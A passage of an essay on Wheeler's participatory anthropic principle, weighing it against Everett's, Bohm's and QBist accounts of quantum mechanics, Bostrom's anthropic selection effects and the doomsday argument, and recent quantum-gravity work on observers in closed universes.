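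Wheeler answered that later observers give the early universe its reality. The cosmic microwave background is a good test of this, because its photons have travelled almost freely since about 380,000 years after the big bang. An astronomer can choose today which polarisation to measure, and on Wheeler's view a photon has no definite polarisation until then. Before they began travelling freely, though, the photons had scattered repeatedly off the electrons of a hot gas that filled the universe. If a piece of mica can complete an observation, it is hard to see why that gas could not have done so.

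Wheeler had no rule that would count the mica and exclude the gas. He could reply that scattering is not yet amplification, but he had admitted that nobody could say how much amplification is enough. If the gas counts, the early universe was real long before anyone looked. If nothing before life counts, later observers have to give reality to everything that led to them, including the particular stars that made their carbon, even though they have records of almost none of it. Wheeler's appeal to communication does not solve this problem, because communicating observers arrived just as late.

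### Quantum mechanics without the premise

Wheeler's principle assumes that a quantum event has no definite outcome until something registers it. Several accounts of quantum mechanics make the same predictions without that assumption.

Barrow and Tipler explain Everett's account with the cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a visible track. A nucleus emits an alpha particle as a wave that spreads in all directions, but only one straight track appears. Nevill Mott and Werner Heisenberg found that Schrödinger's equation alone accounts for the straightness. Once the wave has excited one atom, the scattered wave continues almost straight ahead, within an angle of about 1/(ka), where a is the size of an atom and k is 2π divided by the particle's wavelength. At an energy of 1 MeV this is roughly 10⁻⁵ radians, so the other atoms it excites lie in a line with the first.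 The whole wavefunction contains straight tracks in every direction. Someone who looks into the chamber ends up on a branch with just one of these tracks, and looking does not create it.

They treat the universe in the same way. In general relativity, a closed universe full of radiation has a radius R = R_max sin τ, where τ is a rescaled time that runs from 0 at the big bang to π at the final collapse. In their quantum version, the universe has no definite radius until interactions occur that depend on its size. The first two of these interactions split the universe into branches, each with its own R_max. This resembles Wheeler's idea, except that every possible size occurs on some branch and any suitable interaction will do, so a universe without life would acquire a size in the same way.

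Decoherence explains why we don't see superpositions of large objects. Suppose a photon in Wheeler's beam splitter leaves some trace of its route in the surrounding matter. With the second mirror in place, its chances of reaching the two counters are (1 + v cos φ)/2 and (1 − v cos φ)/2, where v measures how far the two possible traces overlap. If the traces are identical, v is 1 and the interference is complete. If they are entirely different, v is 0 and the photon has a 1/2 chance of reaching each counter, as though it had taken one route. Air molecules and stray light reduce v almost to zero for anything as large as a cat, whether or not anybody is there.

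Decoherence does not single out one outcome, because both remain in the wavefunction. A physicist still has to add something, such as Everett's branches, and a follower of Wheeler can say that the observer must be added. In the terms of Wheeler's 1989 paper, the follower could argue that traces in the air are like the cosmic-ray track in a rock, which contributes nothing to meaning until someone finds it and tells others. But air and light leave their traces without observers, and the interference vanishes whether or not anyone reads them.

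Hidden-variable theories add definite properties instead. In David Bohm's 1952 version, every particle always has a position, and the wavefunction ψ steers it with a velocity of (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ), where m is the particle's mass and Im means the imaginary part. In the two-slit experiment with electrons, each electron follows a definite route through one slit, even when nobody measures it, while the wave goes through both. If the starting positions follow Born's rule, the theory predicts the usual interference bands.

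To keep this definiteness, Bohm's theory allows the motion of one particle to depend instantly on what happens to another far away. Bell proved that no theory in which influences act only locally can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics for entangled particles, and experiments have agreed with quantum mechanics. Barrow and Tipler quote the physicists John Clauser and Abner Shimony, who suggested after such experiments that "perhaps an unheard tree falling in the forest makes no sound after all". Bohm's theory shows that we can reject this suggestion if we give up locality.

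Quantum mechanics is weak evidence for Wheeler's claim because Everett's and Bohm's accounts explain the same results without giving observers the role he gives them, though neither account refutes it.

### The charge of circularity

One objection is that observers arose from the universe, so it seems they cannot have brought it into being. The philosopher Hallberg made this objection precise in *Barrow and Tipler's Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1988). Evolution works through particular reactions among particular molecules, so if molecules are not definite until someone observes them, evolution could never have produced an observer. In 1989, Roger Penrose made the same point about mutations.

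Hallberg saw one possible escape, that reality comes in degrees and unobserved molecules are real enough to react. He found no worked-out version of this idea, and modern logic treats existence as all or nothing. He judged the principle either inconsistent or too undeveloped to assess. His objection assumes that only minds can make things definite, although he knew that Wheeler did not mean awareness by "observation". If rocks and puddles can also make things definite, the molecules needed for evolution can be definite without minds.

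Wheeler accepted that his account was circular. In *Information, Physics, Quantum* he wrote that physics gives rise to observers, observers to information, and information to physics. As in 1977, he preferred a loop to an endless series of deeper levels, which he now rejected as a tower of turtles, each standing on the next.

Another option is to stop the explanation somewhere. Jaroszkiewicz does this for observers. If only an earlier observer can give meaning to the origin of a later one, the series never ends, so he stops at a "primary observer" whose existence physics takes for granted. He accepts that physics may then never explain everything. The explanation could also stop at a basic law that has no further explanation.

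A loop need not be contradictory if its two halves are different kinds of dependence. The big bang could cause observers, while their observations constitute the world that contains the big bang. But consistency doesn't explain why the loop exists, or why it has these laws and not others. This is a serious gap, because the principle was supposed to explain how the universe comes into being. Wheeler called his model of such a loop "inadequate, incomplete, and conceivably totally incorrect".

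John Polkinghorne, a particle physicist who became an Anglican priest, was harsher. According to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, he called the idea that observers bring about their own existence "scientifically incredible". His criticism is fair to the claim that observers literally cause the events that produced them, but less clearly fair to Wheeler, who said that the observer does not influence the past.

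### Gardner's review and Tipler's reply

Martin Gardner, known for his column in *Scientific American*, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in May 1986. He thought the weak principle was true but trivial, and compared it to deducing the position of one's ears and nose from the fact that one wears spectacles. He read Wheeler as requiring conscious minds, and much of his case against the participatory principle depends on that reading. Einstein could not believe that the moon's reality depends on a mouse looking at it, and Gardner asked why a bee would not do if a mouse would. He also argued that minds do not end the chain of observers. The chain may end for Wigner's friend when he opens the box, but for Wigner it continues until he observes the friend.

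These are good objections to Wigner's 1961 view, but they need changing to apply to Wheeler's, because he would have accepted a bee or a stone as an observer.

In his best-known joke, Gardner renamed the final anthropic principle, not Wheeler's, the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle (CRAP). He thought the two principles were connected because, under the participatory principle, a universe that lost its observers would destroy itself. That doesn't follow from Wheeler's version, which requires observers only for some period of time.

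Tipler replied in The New York Review of Books that December. He defended the weak principle, saying it yields a testable relation between how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many improbable steps led to intelligent life. He defended the final principle as a hypothesis with consequences for physics, such as that the universe must be closed. He also corrected Gardner on Everett, saying that an observation splits only the observer, not the whole universe.

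He did not defend the participatory principle. He agreed with Einstein that it is silly to think a mouse's glance could drastically change the universe. In Everett's account, an observation changes only the observer, which he considered a point in its favour. Gardner replied to the letter, "I'm speechless." The letter is consistent with the book, which presents the participatory principle as one option among several.

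### QBism

The QBists, chiefly Christopher Fuchs, Rüdiger Schack and David Mermin, are the physicists who have kept most of Wheeler's idea. Their name was originally short for Quantum Bayesianism. In *On Participatory Realism*, Fuchs (2016) says he took up physics because of Wheeler's writings, though he thinks they are probably "not well-defined enough to be *right* or *wrong*".

For a QBist, a wavefunction summarises what one person, the agent, expects to experience after acting on a photon, rather than describing the photon itself. The agent uses it to decide how to bet. Collapse is only the change in the agent's expectations on seeing a result. Wigner and his friend can assign different states to the same cat without either being wrong.

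What is not personal is the Born rule, which tells any agent how expectations should fit together. Fuchs writes it as

Q(Dⱼ) = (d + 1) Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Dⱼ|Hᵢ) − 1

Here d is the number of possible outcomes of a standard measurement on the system, which is 2 for a photon with two routes. Q(Dⱼ) is the agent's probability for result Dⱼ. The terms on the right concern a reference measurement that the agent imagines making first but does not make. P(Hᵢ) is the probability of its outcome Hᵢ, and P(Dⱼ|Hᵢ) is the probability of Dⱼ after that outcome. If the reference measurement merely revealed something already there, Q(Dⱼ) would equal the sum alone.

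For Wheeler's beam splitter with φ = 0, the sum for the counter that always clicks is 2/3, so the rule gives 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1. Fuchs holds that even a probability of 1 expresses only complete confidence, and that nothing in nature forces the counter to click.

QBism keeps Wheeler's claim that measurements produce new results and don't just reveal existing ones. Fuchs calls each result "a little act of creation". He also shares Wheeler's suspicion that nature has no exact laws at its deepest level. He proposed the name "participatory realism" because he was tired of critics who thought QBism was only about making predictions. He thinks it is also about reality, which agents help to shape.

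QBism drops the idea that the universe needed observers to exist. Fuchs answers Bell's joke by saying that there were no quantum states before there were agents, so there was no wavefunction to collapse. On his account, there were no quantum states on Earth until 1926, when Schrödinger wrote the first one down, but the universe was there all along, made of something else. This avoids the problem of the time before life, but it also removes reading B's support from quantum mechanics, because the theory no longer describes how the early universe became definite. QBism also drops Wheeler's appeal to communication, since each agent uses the theory for himself.

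Fuchs would like to go further and find acts of creation that involve no agent. He calls them QBooms and, though he has no theory of them yet, wonders whether a great many of them might replace the single big bang. This is close to the version of Wheeler's universe of countless elementary acts in which a piece of mica can take the observer's place, so observers would again be unnecessary.

In *A God's eye view is made impossible by quantum mechanics* (November 2026), Cavalcanti uses newer versions of the Wigner's friend thought experiment to argue that no single story can include everything that happens to every observer. Cavalcanti replaces the friend with an artificial intelligence program on a quantum computer far larger and more reliable than any that exists. Its programmer, Alice, shows it a picture of a live or a dead cat, and it reports what it sees. The computer could in principle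 also hold the program in a superposition of seeing both. A follower of Everett would answer that the wavefunction of the universe is a single story that includes everything. If Cavalcanti is right, Wheeler's programme becomes harder, because it needs a community of observers whose answers combine into one world.

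## Why anthropic reasoning makes little use of the principle, 1989 to 2026

In 1989, the year Wheeler announced "it from bit", the philosopher John Leslie published *Universes*, which treats anthropic reasoning as a way to correct for biased evidence. Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002) developed this approach into a general theory. Neither book's argument depends on whether observers bring anything into being.

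### Leslie and Bostrom on selection effects

Leslie's version of the anthropic principle is that intelligent beings can find themselves only where intelligent life is possible. He read Carter's weak principle as applying this to places and times within a universe, and the strong principle as applying it to whole universes. These statements are true by definition, and critics complained that a tautology can't explain anything. Leslie replied, in a passage Bostrom quotes, that it can still be part of an explanation. In his example, three sets of four lions go into a wood and only eleven come out, and the fact that three fours make twelve helps to explain why it is risky to go in.

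Bostrom compares being an observer to fishing with a net. If the net can't hold fish shorter than six inches, you can't infer from a catch of long fish how many short ones are in the pond. Similarly, however rare intelligent life is, any observers will find that it evolved on their own planet. Even a telepathic survey of every civilisation in the cosmos wouldn't help, because all of them would report the same thing.

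Bostrom counted more than thirty anthropic principles and thought many of them confused. He objected that Barrow and Tipler's weak principle mentions carbon-based life, so it isn't the tautology they call it, because observers might be made of something else. He found that none of their three readings of the strong principle was directly about selection effects, and he dismissed PAP in part of a footnote as "irrelevant to the issues we discuss in this book". Separating PAP from selection effects is reasonable, because a selection effect concerns which part of reality observers can see, whereas PAP concerns what reality there is, and a person can accept either without the other.

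### Wheeler's objection to the ensemble

Selection can explain the constants only if there is an ensemble of universes to select from, and by 1989 Wheeler had turned against ensembles. He complained that they require "a supermachine, a scheme, a device, a miracle" to turn out universes in endless variety. He preferred a world put together by the observers of all places and times.

Cosmologists have proposed that inflation, a burst of extremely rapid expansion, could produce the many universes. In some versions, inflation always continues somewhere and keeps producing regions that may have different constants. This is speculative, but it comes with equations, which Wheeler's mechanism lacked. A mechanism that produces many universes also need not be more complicated than one that produces a single universe, just as "print every whole number" is a much shorter instruction than one that spells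 out a particular thousand-digit number. Bostrom adds that an ensemble as a whole need not be fine-tuned, since a small change in its basic settings would still leave some regions fit for life.

### What the existence of observers can show

Some invented numbers illustrate how little our existence does to separate PAP from an ensemble. Suppose that one in a million settings of the constants allows life, and that every universe with such a setting produces observers. Here are three hypotheses:

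| Hypothesis | Chance that some universe has observers | Chance that a given universe has observers | Expected number of universes with observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random universe | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Ten million random universes | 0.99995 | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| One universe under PAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance that all ten million universes are barren is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about e⁻¹⁰, which is 0.000045. If the evidence is that some universe has observers, it favours PAP over the single random universe by a million to one, but over the ensemble by only about 1.00005 to one. Anyone who initially thought the ensemble a hundred times as likely as PAP should still think so. A designer who wanted observers would explain the evidence as well as PAP does.

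Ian Hacking, and later Phil Dowe and Roger White, argued that this is the wrong evidence to use. They held that we need to explain why *this* universe has observers, and that other universes don't make this one any more likely to suit life. Hacking compared the argument for an ensemble to the mistake of a gambler who walks into a room, sees a double six, and concludes that the dice have been rolled many times. If Hacking is right, the relevant chances are those in the table's second column, which favor PAP over the ensemble by a million to one. Defenders of PAP therefore have good reason to agree with him.

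Bostrom rejects this view because we didn't pick out this universe first and then check it for observers, and we could never have found ourselves in one without them. The gambler's conclusion would be reasonable if someone had kept him outside until a double six came up. White replies that we, unlike that gambler, were not waiting outside for a universe that could hold us. The selection effect seems to me the better guide for planets, since the "this planet" version would make life on Earth evidence that life is common, but philosophers still disagree about universes.

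PAP also fails to predict any particular constants. It limits them to values that allow observers, which we already know from being here, and it gives no odds among those values. An ensemble can provide such odds. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg calculated that galaxies could not have formed if the energy of empty space were more than several hundred times the present density of matter. If an ensemble spreads the possible values evenly, most observers should find a value that is not tiny compared with this limit. In 1998 astronomers found a value a little over twice the density of matter, which is only about one per cent of the limit and so lower than most observers should find. But the reasoning did imply that the value would not be exactly zero, whereas many physicists had expected zero. PAP implies the same upper limit but gives no reason to doubt that the value is zero.

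### Two rules for reasoning as an observer

Bostrom came to think that even Carter's and Leslie's principles were too weak. In an infinite universe, random events will somewhere produce a brain having any given experience; a black hole could in principle emit one. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the cosmic microwave background at 2.7 K, the measured value, and a rival puts it at 3.1 K. Both imply that somebody, somewhere, seems to measure 2.7 K, so knowing only that someone does gives us no reason to prefer either theory. We prefer the first because typical observers would measure 2.7 K if it were true, and we assume that we are probably typical. PAP doesn't help us choose, because it guarantees only that there are some observers.

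The missing assumption has two well-known versions:

- The self-sampling assumption (SSA): reason as if you were a random member of the actual observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA): reason as if you were a random member of all the *possible* observers. This favours worlds with more observers.

Let P be the probability you gave a world before taking your own existence into account, n the number of observers in it, and k the number who have exactly your evidence. If everyone belongs to one reference class, the world's new weight is P × k/n under SSA and P × k under SIA. A world without observers gets zero weight under both, because nobody in it has any evidence.

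Suppose you initially assign a probability of 90 per cent to a barren world, 6 per cent to world A with one billion observers, and 4 per cent to world B with ten billion. If you then take into account only that you exist, SSA gives A 60 per cent and B 40, while SIA gives A about 13 per cent and B about 87. Both rules would have given the same answers if PAP had ruled out the barren world from the start and left the odds between A and B at six to four. Because both rules already give zero probability to worlds without observers, banning those worlds makes no difference unless the ban also changes the odds among the rest.

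SIA does affect whether we should believe PAP. It weights the hypotheses in the table by the last column, assuming that inhabited universes have similar populations. This favors the ensemble over PAP by ten to one, and would favor a larger ensemble by more. Bostrom rejects SIA partly because this preference for larger populations would let a philosopher conclude, without making any observations, that the universe is infinite. Under SSA, the ensemble and PAP remain almost equally probable.

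### Wheeler's count and the doomsday argument

Wheeler's own version of the participatory universe might change the odds among inhabited worlds, because it needs more than one observer. He required that observers be able to register as many bits as the universe needs, which he put at 8 × 10⁸⁸. Even if each observer supplied 10²⁰ bits, or ten billion bits a second for about three centuries, the universe would need 8 × 10⁶⁸ observers, whereas only about 10¹¹ humans have been born so far.

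To make up the difference, Wheeler counted future observers too. He justified this with what he called the super-Copernican principle, which rejects "now-centeredness" as firmly as Copernicus rejected the idea that our place is special. Wheeler imagined "billions on billions of sites" still to be occupied, but even if that means 10¹⁸ sites, each would need 8 × 10⁵⁰ observers over its history.

A total this large conflicts with the doomsday argument, which Carter devised and Leslie first discussed in print. It applies SSA to our place in the order of birth. Only one observer can have any given place, so k is 1 and each world's weight is P/n. Being roughly the hundred-billionth human therefore favours a total of 10¹² observers over a total of 8 × 10⁶⁸ by 8 × 10⁵⁶ to one. Counting other civilisations doesn't remove the problem. If each of 10²⁴ stars had already had as many observers as the Earth,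 we would still be among the first 10³⁵, and a random observer would have about a one in 10³⁴ chance of being that early.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott, who independently found a version of the doomsday argument, also appealed to Copernicus. He held that our position among all observers, past, present and future, is not special. Wheeler used the same idea to introduce an immense future population, but if that population exists, we are very early members of it.

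Wheeler could avoid the 1/n factor by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), which multiplies each world's weight by its number of observers, n, and so cancels the factor exactly. He could also deny that we belong in the same reference class as observers billions of years from now. Bostrom finds the doomsday argument inconclusive because it depends on the choice of reference class. Or there could be far fewer later observers, each registering far more bits, though if there were only 10¹² of them, each would have to supply 8 × 10⁷⁶ bits.

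Black holes alone raise the number of bits needed far above Wheeler's figure, and the cosmological horizon, the boundary of the region we can ever see, may raise it further. *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett* (Witten 2026) gives the horizon an entropy of about 10¹²⁰. If that entropy counts toward the bits needed, Wheeler needs roughly 10¹⁰⁰ observers. But Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking, who proposed the horizon's entropy, took it to measure what an observer doesn't know about the regions beyond.

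### Top-down cosmology

Hawking later came closer to Wheeler's view when he and Thomas Hertog proposed a "top-down" cosmology in 2006. They begin with facts about the present, such as space having three large dimensions, and add up the contributions of all the histories that lead to them, whereas the usual method is to begin with an initial state and calculate forwards. Different present facts select different histories, so the universe has no single past that is independent of what one asks. Hertog adapts Wheeler's motto "No question? No answer!" to "No question? No history!" in his book *On the Origin of Time* (2023).

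The method works like conditional probability:

P(history given present facts) = P(history and present facts) / P(present facts)

Suppose the theory makes ten large dimensions a thousand times as probable as three. Someone who sees three discards the histories that lead to ten and compares those that remain. Discarding them doesn't cause the remaining histories to happen. The method also doesn't require a universe to have observers, and the present facts could equally describe a lifeless one. A follower of Wheeler might add that the past consists only of what present records allow, but this is an extra claim about reality that the formula doesn't need.

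### Observers in closed universes

The closest recent parallel to PAP comes from quantum gravity, where theorists have found that a closed universe seems to have only one possible quantum state, while even a single bit has two. Quanta Magazine's *Cosmic Paradox Reveals the Awful Consequence of an Observer-Free Universe* traces the puzzle to 2019, when Juan Maldacena applied a formula developed for black holes to a closed universe. The universe in his calculation had matter and energy but no information, because it had only one possible state.

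One reason to expect this is holography, the idea that everything in a region of space has a complete description on the region's boundary. A closed universe has no boundary, so there is nowhere to put the description. Harlow, Usatyuk and Zhao (2025), in *Quantum mechanics and observers for gravity in a closed universe*, also review a more direct calculation. Take a list of apparently different states of the universe and make a table, M, of how far each overlaps with each of the others. The number of independent states is the number of M's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, that are not zero. To find the overlaps, theorists add up contributions from every possible shape of spacetime, including wormholes that join separate copies of the universe. The result is that

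(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² = λ₁² + λ₂² + ...

None of the eigenvalues is negative, so this can be true only if at most one of them is nonzero. All the apparently different states are then the same state.

To recover the variety we see, Harlow and colleagues treat the observer differently from everything else. Decoherence entangles any large object with its surroundings, and they represent this by adding a copy of the observer outside the universe and entangling it with the original. Adding the copy shrinks the errors in the overlaps from the size of the overlaps themselves to about e⁻ˢ, where S is the observer's entropy, and the observer then has up to about eˢ states available. For a human, the error is around e to the power of −10²⁴.

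*The gravitational path integral from an observer's point of view* (Abdalla, Antonini and colleagues, 2025) changes the sum over spacetimes instead. It includes only spacetimes in which the observer's path runs unbroken from the starting state to the matching final state, which removes many of the wormholes. In the paper's simplified model, with one dimension of space, the number of states rises from 1 to d², where d grows exponentially as gravity gets weaker.

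In these calculations, a closed universe without an observer still has one state, whereas under PAP it could not exist at all. The results therefore don't establish Wheeler's view that the observer gives the universe its content. The calculations also assume a universe that already contains an observer and determine what that observer can distinguish. Abdalla and colleagues keep the usual rules for questions that don't concern an observer's experience. For Harlow and colleagues, the single state can mean that "there can be no external observer", because nobody can stand outside a closed universe to measure it.

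These observers need not be alive, either. In *Closed Universe, Quantum Entanglement and Observers* (2026), the observer is a vector boson, a kind of particle. This raises the same difficulty as Wheeler's piece of mica, because if a particle can be the observer, requiring observers does not mean requiring life.

The theorists disagree about how to include the observer. McBride (2026), in *The Observer Paradigm in Semiclassical Gravity*, compares the two rules in one simple model. One rule gives the smaller of e^S and e^(2S₀) states, and the other gives e^(S + 2S₀), where S₀ is large when gravity is weak. Only the first rule makes the observer's own size a limit on the number of states. McBride would accept both descriptions, with and without an observer, and not try to derive either from the other.

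Harlow (2026), in *Observers, α-parameters, and the Hartle-Hawking state*, calls the proposals "still rather speculative" and notes that we may not live in a closed universe, or that the argument for a single state may contain a mistake. He also argues that the rule of Abdalla and colleagues can fail when observers arise by random fluctuation, because it leaves out cases where one universe vanishes and another appears with an observer in it, and these cases may contribute the most. This is a version of Bostrom's problem of freak observers. If most observers in a theory arise by accident, it is hard for any of them to trust their evidence about the past.

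Zhao (2026), in *It from Bit*, now thinks that universes like ours, whose expansion is speeding up, need no new rule. The single state describes the universe from outside, where she thinks quantum mechanics doesn't apply. An observer inside can still have many states, as she shows in a one-dimensional toy universe. She counts some of her own earlier work among the "conceptually misguided attempts" to do quantum mechanics from the outside. Zhao calls her result a concrete realisation of Wheeler's "It from Bit", but her bits are classical statistics from which an observer's quantum mechanics emerges, whereas Wheeler's were answers that observers had to obtain.
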